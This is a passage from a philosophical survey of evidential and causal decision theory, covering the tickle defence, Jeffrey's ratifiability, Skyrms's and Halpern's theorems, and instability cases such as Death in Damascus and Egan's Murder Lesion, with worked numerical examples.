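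We can now put numbers on Lewis's worry about agents who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. When Leo learned earlier that he had a craving, his evidential values for smoking and abstaining became −89 and −90, but that calculation assumed his introspection was infallible. Suppose instead that it is right 99 times in 100, whether or not he has a craving, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the lesion. He introspects and seems to find a craving.

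Of 100,000 people with the same result, 99,000 really have the craving, and 89,100 of these smoke while 9,900 abstain. The other 1,000 have no craving, and 100 of these smoke while 900 abstain. As before, nine in ten of those with a craving have the lesion, and one in ten of those without. So 80,200 of the 89,200 smokers have the lesion (89.9%), as do 9,000 of the 10,800 abstainers (83.3%). The gap is 6.6 percentage points, well over Leo's threshold of one point, so an evidential Leo abstains.

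| Accuracy of introspection | Chance of lesion if he smokes | Chance of lesion if he abstains | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.9% | 83.3% | −88.9 | −83.3 |
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.3% | −89.0 | −89.3 |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | −89 | −90 |

Leo smokes if he is right about his craving 99.9% of the time. If his error rate is e, the residual correlation is 0.8 × [9e/(1 + 8e) − e/(9 − 8e)]. His choice switches when this equals 0.01, which happens when e is about 0.0014, so he has to be right roughly 99.86% of the time to smoke. The threshold is the same if he seems to find no craving.

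The requirement is so high because few people with this reading abstain, and misread people make up more than 8% of those who do, compared with 1% of the whole group. So if Leo abstains, he has some reason to suspect that he never had the craving. The requirement would be lower if cravings had less effect on behaviour. If 60% of people with a craving smoked and 40% of people without one did, 99% accuracy would be enough.

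The example assumes that the craving itself moves people, whatever they believe about it. If Leo's choice depended only on what he found by introspection, abstaining would tell him nothing new, and poor introspection wouldn't undermine the defence. So the defence can work even for an agent who is often wrong about its desires. It runs into trouble when a desire influences the agent's choice more reliably than the agent perceives the desire. This seems true of at least some cravings, though the numbers in the example are invented.

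### Ahmed's division of cases

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed examines supposedly realistic Newcomb problems and, according to Schwarz, rejects all except versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He uses the tickle defence against the medical cases because he thinks a smoker can usually notice the urge to smoke.

Ahmed also has an argument that needs less self-knowledge. Suppose that EDT advises the smoker to abstain, and that she knows both that smoking is worse news than abstaining and that, if she abstains, it will be for that reason. If she then abstains, she learns only that she abstained because smoking was worse news. That may reveal that she is inclined to follow EDT, but it is no evidence about her genes. So smoking was not worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

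Schwarz, who isn't sure he entirely follows Ahmed's argument, tries to construct a case that escapes it. The gene causes a desire so overwhelming that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, while people without the gene have a weak desire at most. The smoker doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know this because she doesn't know how strong her desire is. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be a very good sign, and EDT tells her to abstain. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply because she is not in a position to know that smoking is worse news given her own desires. Schwarz is not fully convinced that his story is coherent. If it is, Ahmed might still call it unrealistic, but Schwarz thinks that one clearly imaginable case of bad advice is enough to cause trouble for EDT.

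Ahmed favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so he does not want the defence to succeed there. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend the argument that evidential choosers can expect in advance to do better in such problems. Weatherson (2024) replies in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that this shows little, because for almost any two theories there are cases where each does better on average than the other. He describes a case with a sequence of choices where EDT predictably does worse.

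The threshold makes it easier than it looked for Ahmed to accept the defence for smokers but not for boxes. Suppose self-knowledge reduces the residual correlation to 0.05 in both problems. Ruth then smokes, because her threshold for smoking is 0.1, but still takes one box, because the threshold there is 0.001. Cravings need not differ in kind from whatever the predictor detects. The weakness of this answer is that it depends on Ruth's utilities. Most people think lung cancer is far more than ten times as bad as missing a cigarette, and at a ratio of a thousand to one she would need as much precision as the player with the boxes. Ahmed would then again have to claim that a smoker's self-knowledge is nearly perfect.

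Some evidentialists prefer to do without the defence. The blog post *Did EDT get it right all along?* argues that the evidential answer is correct in medical cases too, so those cases need no explaining away. Few people accept this, and it invites Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news, as an ostrich might. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) upholds the charge but argues that Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for it, because theories without this fault also recommend taking one box.

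### Ramsey, Price and the agent's own point of view

The threshold doesn't matter if Frank Ramsey was right that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event", a remark Huttegger quotes. On his view, other people can treat my act as a sign of the past, and so can I later on, but while I am choosing, it bears only on the future. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so for the player r is exactly zero however little he knows about himself, and an evidential agent takes both boxes at any stakes.

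*Egan and Agents* sets out and criticizes an argument of Price's that reaches much the same conclusion. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Scientists have found that a bodily state that precedes migraine makes people eat chocolate, and that chocolate doesn't cause migraine. Say a migraine has a value of −100 for Coco and eating chocolate has a value of 1, and the chance that he is in this state is 90% if he eats and 20% if he doesn't. The evidential values are −89 for eating and −20 for abstaining.

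Price objects to Coco's use of the 20% figure. It describes people who go without chocolate for all sorts of reasons, many because they don't want any. Coco would be abstaining to avoid bad news, and that motive supplies "an alternative causal explanation of his decision to decline", in which the bodily state plays no part. Someone making a probability judgement should use all the relevant evidence, and Coco knows his own motive. He therefore needs the probability that he is in the state given that he abstains to avoid the news, and he has no figure for that. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate, since the pleasure is the one thing he can be sure of.

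This needs less self-knowledge than Eells's defence. Coco only has to know why he would abstain, and can be quite wrong about how much he wants chocolate. It also casts doubt on the calculation about Leo, because the 83.3% came from people who abstained for ordinary reasons. When Leo abstains because of the figures, the calculation applies to him only if his craving affects whether the figures persuade him. His craving might have that effect, since people who badly want a cigarette can be quick to find a flaw in an argument against having one.

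*Egan and Agents* accepts for the sake of argument that Coco's motive puts him in a special group, but argues that Price infers too much from it. If Coco eats, he is still probably in the pre-migraine state, so the only unknown is how probable that state is if he abstains. Price's reasoning also seems to give the wrong result in a case of Andy Egan's, where Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths and believes that only a psychopath would press it. If Paul held back to avoid learning that he was a psychopath, he too would belong to a group for which the probability is unknown. By Price's reasoning he should ignore the correlation and press, and probably die. The two cases do differ, because pressing would be what killed Paul, whereas chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but this reply appeals to causes.

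*Egan and Agents* proposes a remedy that requires no self-knowledge. When an agent can see that a correlated fact is causally independent of its choice, it should replace the two conditional probabilities with a single made-up value, by default their average. For Coco this is 55%, which gives −54 for eating and −55 for abstaining. The remedy works, but the agent must first distinguish causation from mere correlation, a distinction evidentialists hoped to avoid.

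Price's argument is also much weaker in Newcomb's problem than in Coco's. The predictor's successes may well include people who took one box because doing so would be good news. If so, the player does have statistics on people who chose for the same reason he would, and nearly all of them left with a million.

Schwarz mentions a later view, which Price defended in 1992, that anyone who really believes the contents of the box depend evidentially on their choice must also believe that the contents depend on it causally, whatever the story stipulates. *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* develops the related idea that the causal facts in Newcomb problems may not be what causal theorists assume, and that this is why EDT and CDT appear to disagree. If the choice does affect the contents, a causal agent should also take one box, so the two rules agree, but on the opposite choice from the one Eells wanted.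 Schwarz doesn't accept Price's claim, because he thinks we can clearly understand a situation in which a choice is evidence about the contents of the box but has no effect on them.

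## Ratifiability, 1983 onward

In 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey offered evidential agents another way to reach the causal choice. For each option, the agent supposes that it has finally decided on that option, and checks whether the option would still look best. The agent can do this without detecting a craving or working out why it leans one way. An option that passes the test is ratifiable, and Jeffrey's maxim is to choose a ratifiable option. Sobel quotes another of Jeffrey's wordings of the maxim: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

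*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) recounts that Newcomb's problem and similar cases had convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential value is not always the right one. So Jeffrey's maxim told the agent to do something other than maximize evidential value, whereas Eells had kept the evidential rule and argued that an agent who knows itself will choose correctly by it.

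### Deciding and doing

The test evaluates act B on the supposition that the agent has decided on act A. This makes sense only if deciding and doing are separate events. If the player supposed that he took one box, the probability of the million given that he also took both would be undefined, because that combination has probability zero. But he can decide on one box and, through some mishap, end up with both. As long as this has some small probability, the conditional probabilities are defined. Jeffrey's examples of mishaps, which Sobel repeats, include a stroke that stops a prisoner from confessing as he had decided to, and a dose of truth serum that makes him confess when he had decided not to. A change of mind doesn't count, because the agent is supposing that its decision is final.

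Write dA for "the agent has finally decided on A". The evidential value of B, given that decision, is:

V(B | dA) = P(S₁ | B and dA) × u(B, S₁) + P(S₂ | B and dA) × u(B, S₂)

An act A is ratifiable if V(A | dA) is at least as great as V(B | dA) for every alternative B.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 9 times in 10, and the prediction tracks the player's decision, so that he learns nothing more about the opaque box from a slip in carrying that decision out.

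| The player has decided on | Chance of the million | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Both boxes | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Whether he has decided on one box or both, taking both looks better by $1,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not. The ordinary evidential rule compares the $900,000 in the top row with the $101,000 in the bottom row, but Jeffrey's test only allows comparisons within a row.

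Jeffrey used the Prisoner's Dilemma to make the same point. In his version, each prisoner serves 1 year if both keep silent and 4 if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 10. Each is almost certain that the other will choose as he does, so under the ordinary evidential rule he should keep silent and expect about 1 year. But a prisoner who has decided on silence can be almost sure that his partner is silent too, and would do better to confess and go free. One who has decided to confess expects 4 years if he goes through with it and 10 if he doesn't, so only confessing is ratifiable.

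### Why the test agrees with causal decision theory

Both calculations assumed that once the agent has made its decision, whether it carries the decision out gives no further evidence about the state. In the terms used earlier, the decision screens off the performance from the state:

P(S | B and dA) = P(S | dA), for every act B

Substituting this into the definition of V(B | dA) gives:

V(B | dA) = P(S₁ | dA) × u(B, S₁) + P(S₂ | dA) × u(B, S₂)

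The probabilities on the right no longer depend on B, so this is the causal formula with the agent's original probabilities replaced by the ones it would have after deciding on A. If screening off holds, an act is therefore ratifiable exactly when CDT would endorse it for an agent that had just decided on it.

When one act is better in every state, as in Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Ruth's cigarette, CDT recommends it whatever the probabilities, so it is the only ratifiable act. Otherwise, deciding on an act can change which act CDT recommends, so an act may be ratifiable even though an undecided causal agent would reject it.

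### How much the agent has to know

Jeffrey's test requires much less self-knowledge than the tickle defence, as the case of Leo, the smoker who believes in the lesion, shows. Suppose Leo has not examined his cravings at all. He thinks he has an 82% chance of carrying the lesion if he decides to smoke and an 18% chance if he decides to abstain, and that failing to carry out his decision would tell him nothing more about the lesion. If he has decided to smoke, smoking is worth −81 and abstaining −82. If he has decided to abstain, smoking is worth −17 and abstaining −18. Smoking is better either way, so it is the only ratifiable choice. With the tickle defence, Leo had to read his craving correctly about 99.86% of the time to reach the same result.

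According to Sobel, Eells thought that this smaller demand on self-knowledge might be part of what attracted Jeffrey to the idea.

In return, the evidentialist has to give up the original rule. When Leo notices his craving, his beliefs change, and the original rule then favours smoking. When he merely supposes that he has made a decision, his actual beliefs stay the same. Smoking still has an evidential value of −81 and abstaining a value of −18, so he would abstain under the original rule. He smokes only because he has adopted a different rule for comparing the options.

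Sobel nevertheless calls Jeffrey's revision relatively conservative, because it adds no causal terms to the theory. It adds only the notion of a decision as distinct from the act and prior to it.

### Slips that are evidence

Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the screening-off assumption fails, because anything that might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision is likely to affect the other in the same way. Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess. If he goes through with it, he expects 4 years. If something keeps him silent, it has probably kept his partner silent too, and he expects 1 year. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable, and by the same reasoning keeping silent is. Jeffrey still thought that confessing was right.

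The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee slips. Suppose the player has decided on both boxes but takes only one by mistake. The chance of the million is 90% if the predictor foresaw the slip and 10% if not. When the predictor foresees a fraction q of such slips, the chance of the million after a slip is 0.1 + 0.8q, compared with 0.1 if the player takes both boxes as he decided. One box then looks better whenever 800,000 × q is more than 1,000, or q is above 1/800. A predictor who foresees one slip in 700 therefore makes two-boxing unratifiable. If the predictor foresees slips in the other direction equally well, one-boxing becomes ratifiable.

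How often the player slips makes no difference, because the calculation already supposes that he has slipped. In this respect Jeffrey's test is more fragile than the tickle defence. When Leo knew about his craving, he could still smoke if 5% of carriers who decided against a cigarette lit one anyway. Under Jeffrey's test, if only carriers slipped, abstaining would be ratifiable even at a slip rate of one in a million, because smoking after a decision to abstain would prove that he had the lesion. If everyone slips occasionally, abstaining becomes ratifiable once carriers slip about 7% more often than other people, since a slip then raises the chance of the lesion from 18% to 19%.

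Ahmed's remedy for slips, which was to treat trying to smoke as the option, doesn't help here. If the options are decisions, the test requires a probability given that the agent has finally decided to take one box and has also finally decided to take both boxes, and there is no such probability.

Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's story is as plausible as Jeffrey found it. The influences in the story cannot work by changing a prisoner's mind, so they have to be things like strokes, and it is hard to see why one prisoner would have a stroke only if the other did. But Sobel thinks the case only has to be possible, and he offers a more natural one, the Popcorn Problem, in which a man believes that a hidden signal sends him to the lobby when there is popcorn.

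If the man has finally decided to stay in his seat but finds himself on the way to the lobby, the obvious explanation is that the signal has overridden his decision, so there is probably popcorn. With the numbers used earlier, going is worth 9 on that supposition and staying is worth about 0, so staying is not ratifiable. Going is ratifiable, because a decision to go is already a sign of popcorn, and only an unrelated accident would keep him from carrying it out. So if he follows the maxim, he will go to a counter that he has good reason to think is empty.

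### Putting causes into the definition

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, defined ratifiability in a way that makes slips irrelevant. Skyrms uses an equivalent definition, and so does the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, whose theorem comes up below. For this definition, one works out the probabilities of the states on the supposition that the agent chooses A, and uses those same probabilities for every alternative:

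U(B | A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(B, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(B, S₂)

An option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every option B. The probabilities used to calculate U(B | A) are conditional on A but not on B, so it doesn't matter what doing B after choosing A would indicate. On this definition, van Fraassen's prisoner should confess, and two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor foresees every slip between choice and act. In the Popcorn Problem, both going and staying are ratifiable.

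Skyrms points out that V(A) always equals U(A | A), because both are calculated from the probabilities of the states given A. EDT and the ratifiability test therefore assign an act the same value and differ only in what they compare that value with.

To use this definition, an agent must already know which facts its acts do not influence, which is the kind of causal judgement Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Skyrms concludes that rescuing Jeffrey's system cannot be the main value of ratifiability, because anyone who has identified the acts and states can calculate causal expected utility directly.

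That seems right, and Jeffrey's own version faces a milder form of the objection. His test agrees with CDT only if slips are uninformative about the state, and the usual reason for thinking they are uninformative is that the slip and the state have no common cause. The agent can apply the test without using causal terms, but causal beliefs still explain why its conditional probabilities give the right answer, as they did in Eells's defence.

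Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, formalizes Jeffrey's notion and then obtains the same structure more directly from a theory of counterfactual beliefs, which are beliefs about what would be true if things were otherwise. A player who is certain of taking both boxes can still have a belief about what he would find if he took one, although he gives that act a probability of zero. One consequence of the theory is that Bayesian decision theory and CDT coincide, given appropriate formalizations and certain restrictions on beliefs. Some restriction is necessary because a player who believed that the opaque box would have been full if he had taken it alone would have a reason to take one box.

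### Skyrms's two theorems

Skyrms proves that, under fairly weak conditions, choosing a ratifiable act ensures that the act is causally best when the agent finally acts. Suppose an agent deliberates until it is certain that it will do A, and its probabilities for the states given each act change without jumps. If A is ratifiable throughout the last stretch of deliberation, then A has the highest causal expected utility at the end.

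The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other act B had a higher causal expected utility than A at the end. The agent is by then certain of A, so conditioning on A leaves its probabilities unchanged, and B would also be better than A given A. Since the probabilities change continuously, B would already have been better given A slightly earlier. A would then not have been ratifiable during the last stretch, contrary to the assumption.

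Evidentialists hoped for something stronger: that by the time the agent acts, the evidential value of every option equals its causal value. Skyrms proves that no reasonable model of deliberation can guarantee this. In his example, the Nice Demon, a demon that wants the agent to do well has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform. If the prediction is correct, the agent gets 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. Otherwise it gets nothing. The agent is certain that the demon is right and starts out 90% confident that it will perform act 1.

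The evidential values of acts 1 and 2 stay at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. For them to change, the agent would have to start giving positive probability to a mismatch between its act and the demon's prediction, which it had given probability zero. This would expose it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it regards as fair when it makes them but that together guarantee a loss. If the agent settles on act 1, it is certain that the demon predicted act 1, so the causal value of act 1 is 1 and that of act 2 is 0. If it settles on act 2, the causal values are 0 and 2. Either way, the rejected act has a causal value of 0, which differs from its evidential value.

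This generalizes the gap in Jeffrey's 1981 argument, where growing surer of an act left the conditional probabilities unchanged. Skyrms adds in a note that the result may not be decisive, because a defender could argue that some kinds of rational agent should not be allowed to start with such probabilities.

Skyrms also proves what he calls the ratifiability lemma, which is about agents that can foresee their own choices. Suppose an agent will receive some information, update on it, and then perform the act with the highest causal expected utility. If it knows this, and knows which act it would choose in response to each thing it might learn, it can be certain in advance that it will choose a ratifiable act. Any act it might choose is best given each piece of information that would lead to it. The act is therefore also best given that one of those pieces arrives, which is the same as being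 best given that the agent chooses it. Skyrms notes that the information may come from thinking alone.

An agent like this is certain from the start that it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Since it gives one-boxing a probability of zero, the evidential value of one-boxing is undefined and EDT cannot recommend it, so EDT and CDT do not conflict here. According to Skyrms, the troublesome cases for such an agent are ones like the Nice Demon. If the agent in that case is 90% confident that it will choose act 1, act 2 has the higher evidential value but act 1 has the higher causal value. The lemma assumes an agent that maximizes causal expected utility, so it does not apply to an evidential agent.

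### Equilibrium, and when a ratifiable act exists

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Ratifiability applies a similar idea to a single agent, as a game of Harper's illustrates. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your opponent's.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
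| You play top | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| You play bottom | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

You are sure that your opponent will make the best response to whatever you choose, though neither of you can influence the other. An evidential agent plays top, expecting 3 from top and 2 from bottom. But top is not ratifiable, because if you have chosen it, you expect your opponent to play left, and bottom would then give you 10. Bottom is ratifiable, because if you have chosen it, you expect right, and bottom then gives you 2 while top would give you 0. Bottom with right is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. The maxim therefore agrees with standard game theory here, but people who play top still get more, so a convinced one-boxer will object as before.

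Some decision problems have a ratifiable act only if the agent may randomize, just as some games have a Nash equilibrium only if the players may. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) works out when randomizing is enough. In his example, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent to leave. Whichever box the agent chooses, the other then looks better, so neither choice is ratifiable. If the agent instead uses a device that picks red with probability α, and the money is then in the red box with probability 1 − α, red is worth $1,000 × (1 − α) and blue $1,000 × α. The two are equal at α = ½, so a fair coin toss is ratifiable.

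Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists, for a finite set of acts and states, if two conditions hold:

- Randomizing is free. A mixture of acts yields, in each state, just the corresponding mixture of their outcomes.
- Randomizing is not evidence in itself. The probability of a state given a mixture is the corresponding mixture of its probabilities given each act, so that P(S | mixture) = α × P(S | a) + (1 − α) × P(S | b).

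The proof closely follows the proof that Nash equilibria exist. Each mixture x has a set of mixtures that look best on the supposition that the agent has chosen x, and x is ratifiable if it belongs to that set. Under the two conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one mixture is ratifiable.

Either condition can fail. Thinking up a random choice takes effort, and Halpern considers it reasonable to count this effort against randomizing. He and Rafael Pass showed that even a tiny penalty for randomizing leaves rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium. The condition about evidence fails if the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomize, because red then looks better given any mixture. The decision theorist Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, points out that a random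 device may also be unrelated to the state. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the money is in the red box, whether or not it uses the device, then blue looks better than any mixture.

### Several ratifiable acts, or only a poor one

In the Nice Demon problem, both acts are ratifiable, so the agent needs a further rule to choose between them. Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest causal expected utility by the agent's present beliefs. The agent is 90% confident that the demon predicted act 1, so act 1 is worth 0.9 and act 2 is worth 0.2, and by this rule the agent should perform act 1. An alternative is to compare the value of each act on the supposition that the agent chooses it, which amounts to applying EDT to the ratifiable acts only. Act 2 is then worth 2 and act 1 is worth 1, so the agent should perform act 2.

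The alternative looks better here. The agent is certain to get 2 if it performs act 2, and under Harper's rule it settles for 1 only because it expected to. If its initial confidence in act 1 had been below two-thirds, the same rule would have selected act 2.

In the Popcorn Problem, however, the man should go to the lobby under the alternative rule, because going is worth 9 if he has decided to go and staying is worth about 0 if he has decided to stay. Under Harper's rule he should stay in his seat, because he thinks popcorn is unlikely. So each rule seems to go wrong in a case that the other handles well. The cases differ in that the man has independent information about the popcorn, whereas the agent facing the demon has only a guess about itself, and neither rule distinguishes these two kinds of belief.

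Sometimes the only ratifiable act is a bad one. Harper discusses an example of Skyrms's in which you choose one of three shells and keep what is under it. A very good predictor has already placed the money:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Choose shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

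If you choose shell 2, you will wish you had chosen shell 3, and vice versa. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, and it pays ten cents. Harper calculates that shell 1 has the highest causal expected utility only if you are at least about 99.86% sure that the predictor expected you to choose it.

Harper proposes randomizing. If you choose shell 2 with probability two-thirds and shell 3 with probability one-third, and the predictor foresees the odds but not the result, each of those shells is worth about $73 and the mixture is ratifiable. This solution depends on Halpern's conditions. If you can't randomize, then under Harper's rule you should take the ten cents.

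Harper accepts that his rule can overrule CDT. He argues that committing to an unratifiable act gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational. Joyce calls a principle of this kind "No Regrets". In its weak form, you may not choose an act you know you will regret if there is an alternative you would not regret. The shell game is a strong objection even to the weak form, because most people would rather win $10 and wish they had won $100 than win ten cents with no regrets. Armendt holds that CDT needs no extra principle or screening procedure to avoid counterexamples. Halpern agrees with Joyce that the agent should follow CDT, even if the agent has some regret afterwards.

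### Jeffrey's retreat

According to Sobel, Jeffrey supported the maxim in 1981 but had lost confidence in it by the time he was finishing the 1983 edition, in which he published it. In the preface, he claims that the maxim gives the right solutions in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, and Sobel suspects that he added the bracketed words at the last minute. Jeffrey changed his mind because of van Fraassen's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

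In *Decision*, a later text, Jeffrey writes that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases", and that he recast it in 1988 and 1993. He now argues that Newcomb problems are not really decision problems, because they supply too much information. Suppose a player is told that the opaque box holds the million for 90% of people who take only that box and 10% of people who take both, and that 90% of people who find it full take one box. Together, these figures imply that his own probability of taking one box is exactly 50%. If he leans towards taking both, and that probability falls to 20%, the figures can't all stay the same. For example, if he keeps the chance of the million at 90% for one-boxers and 10% for two-boxers, the share of full boxes that go to one-boxers falls to about 69%.

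In an ordinary decision, Jeffrey says, the probability of an outcome given an act stays fixed while the agent makes up its mind, and the reverse probability, of the act given the outcome, can change. In a Newcomb problem, a hidden state drives both the act and the outcome, so the probabilities given that state stay fixed instead. Jeffrey concludes that a smoker who believes in the gene is finding out what he was already disposed to do, rather than deciding whether to quit. If such cases are not decisions, they are not counterexamples to the original evidential rule, which then needs no ratifiability test.

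The argument from too much information is weaker than it looks, because the usual story specifies only the 90% and 10% figures and leaves the player free to revise the rest. A causal theorist can also reply that deciding provides evidence. A player who firmly resolves to take both boxes learns something about what he will do, and this can outweigh the statistics he started with. Jeffrey concedes that in Newcomb's own story it seems obvious that you can take either one box or both. His doubts are more convincing for smokers who have "quit" many times and may reasonably wonder whether they can simply choose to quit.

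Even so, he still thought that a smoker who believed in the gene would be foolish to quit.

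## Problems in which no choice stays best

Jeffrey's smoker, like the player in Newcomb's problem, has an act that is better in every state, so no change of belief during deliberation can make another act better. In other cases, each option looks worse than another as soon as the agent leans towards it. Philosophers call this decision instability. Such cases are a harder test of the idea that self-knowledge leads EDT and CDT to recommend the same act, and some think they pose a serious problem for CDT itself.

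### Death in Damascus

The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper, who adapted an old story that Armendt (2019) quotes in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says, "I am coming for you tomorrow". That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

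To turn this into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper added that Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks in advance from very reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book correctly names the city he will be in. The man therefore treats being in a city as strong evidence that Death will be there too.

In the original, the two cities are equally attractive. Khan uses a lopsided version in which surviving is worth 10 and the journey costs 1:

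| | Appointment is in Damascus | Appointment is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| The man stays | 0 | 10 |
| The man flees | 9 | −1 |

Suppose the book is right 99% of the time, whichever city the man ends up in. The evidential values are:

V(stay) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

V(flee) = 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9

An evidential agent expects to die in either city, so it stays and saves the fare. A causal agent uses its current probability that Death is in Aleppo, p:

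U(stay) = 10p

U(flee) = 9 × (1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p

So it recommends staying if p is above 0.45 and fleeing if p is below 0.45. But p depends on what the man expects to do. If he expects to flee with probability f, then p = 0.99f + 0.01 × (1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f.

| Probability that he will flee | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | U(stay) | U(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 25.5% | 2.55 | 6.45 |
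| 44.9% | 45% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 74.5% | 7.45 | 1.55 |
| 100% | 99% | 9.9 | −0.9 |

If he is sure he will stay, he would much rather flee, and vice versa, so neither act is ratifiable. The two acts are equally good only when p is 0.45, which requires f = 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. Khan gives 0.474, but that figure does not follow from these payoffs if the book is right 99% of the time.

With these payoffs, the book only has to be right more than 55% of the time for the instability to arise. If it is right from 50% to 55% of the time, a man who has decided to stay is still content to stay, and EDT and CDT agree. An evidential agent stays however accurate the book is, because V(stay) is always higher than V(flee) by exactly the amount the journey takes off the payoff.

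### Murder Lesion

In Death in Damascus, CDT keeps changing its recommendation. Andy Egan argued in 2007 that in similar cases CDT gives a definite answer and the answer is wrong. In his example Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she hits him but very badly if she misses, because Alfred always finds out about attempts on his life. Mary is a trained shot and thinks she would probably hit him. But she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them attempt murder and then spoils their aim at the critical moment.

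Joyce supposes that 30% of Mary's population have the lesion. 70% of people with the lesion shoot and always miss, while 10% of people without it shoot and always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. Mary's probability that she will shoot is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28, and her probability that she has the lesion if she shoots is 0.21/0.28 = 0.75. If she refrains, it is 0.125.

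U(shoot) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

V(shoot) = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5

So at the start, a causal Mary prefers to shoot and an evidential Mary refrains. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational, because people should not choose the option they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. *Egan and Agents* describes informal polls of philosophers without training in decision theory, most of whom shared his view about the psychopath button.

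This reverses the smoking lesion, where EDT seemed to give the advice that hardly anyone accepts. Mary's shot doesn't give her the lesion, just as Ruth's cigarette doesn't give her the gene. But Ruth would get the same pleasure from smoking whatever her genes are, whereas the lesion determines what Mary's shot will do. Learning that she is about to shoot therefore gives Mary evidence about the effects of shooting, which a causal agent ought to care about.

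Some philosophers accept that Egan has refuted CDT. In *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood finds Egan's counterexamples compelling and proposes a new theory that accommodates them while staying as close to CDT as possible.

### Thinking again before acting

Other causal theorists reply that Egan stopped the calculation too early. According to Armendt, CDT is right to recommend shooting given the beliefs Mary starts with. But once she notices that she prefers shooting, she has reason to think that she has the lesion, and CDT then favours refraining. Armendt suggests that Egan's intuition comes from updating Mary's beliefs for her, while still judging CDT by its recommendation for her original beliefs.

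That answers the charge that CDT is committed to shooting, but still leaves open what Mary should do. If she becomes sure she will refrain, her probability of having the lesion falls to 12.5%, and shooting is worth 7.5.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) looks for a point at which deliberation can settle in such problems. His guiding maxim is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. In his example, Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pushing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but this would rise to 90% if he were sure he would push, and fall to zero if he were sure he wouldn't. Pushing is at first worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. Once he is sure that he will push, it is worth −89, so he regrets the decision before he has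 carried it out.

Arntzenius thinks that when pushing has the higher expected utility, Johnny should become only a little more confident that he will push, rather than certain. He should then adjust his confidence that he is a psychopath, recalculate the expected utilities, and repeat until his credences stop changing. With these numbers, they settle when he thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that he is a psychopath and about a 10% chance that he will push. Pushing and not pushing then both have an expected utility of 0.

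Following game theorists, Arntzenius calls this end point a mixed decision, which he tentatively identifies with the credences Johnny has in his own acts at the end of rational deliberation. He doesn't mean that Johnny should roll a die. People hardly ever have a chance device that they can set and leave to act for them, and if Johnny had one, he would face a different problem with more options. Arntzenius admits that his view is odd, because on it decision theory would evaluate those credences but not whether pushing the button is rational.

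Joyce reaches a similar conclusion by separating two questions that Egan conflates: how an agent should evaluate its acts and when it should act on that evaluation. On his view, Mary should always evaluate shooting by her current beliefs. But she should act on the result only if those beliefs reflect all her available evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence about what she is likely to do. They must also be compatible with her being confident that she will do whatever has the highest expected utility. Her initial beliefs meet neither condition. She prefers shooting, yet gives it a probability of only 0.28, and shooting looks good only because she thinks she is unlikely to do it.

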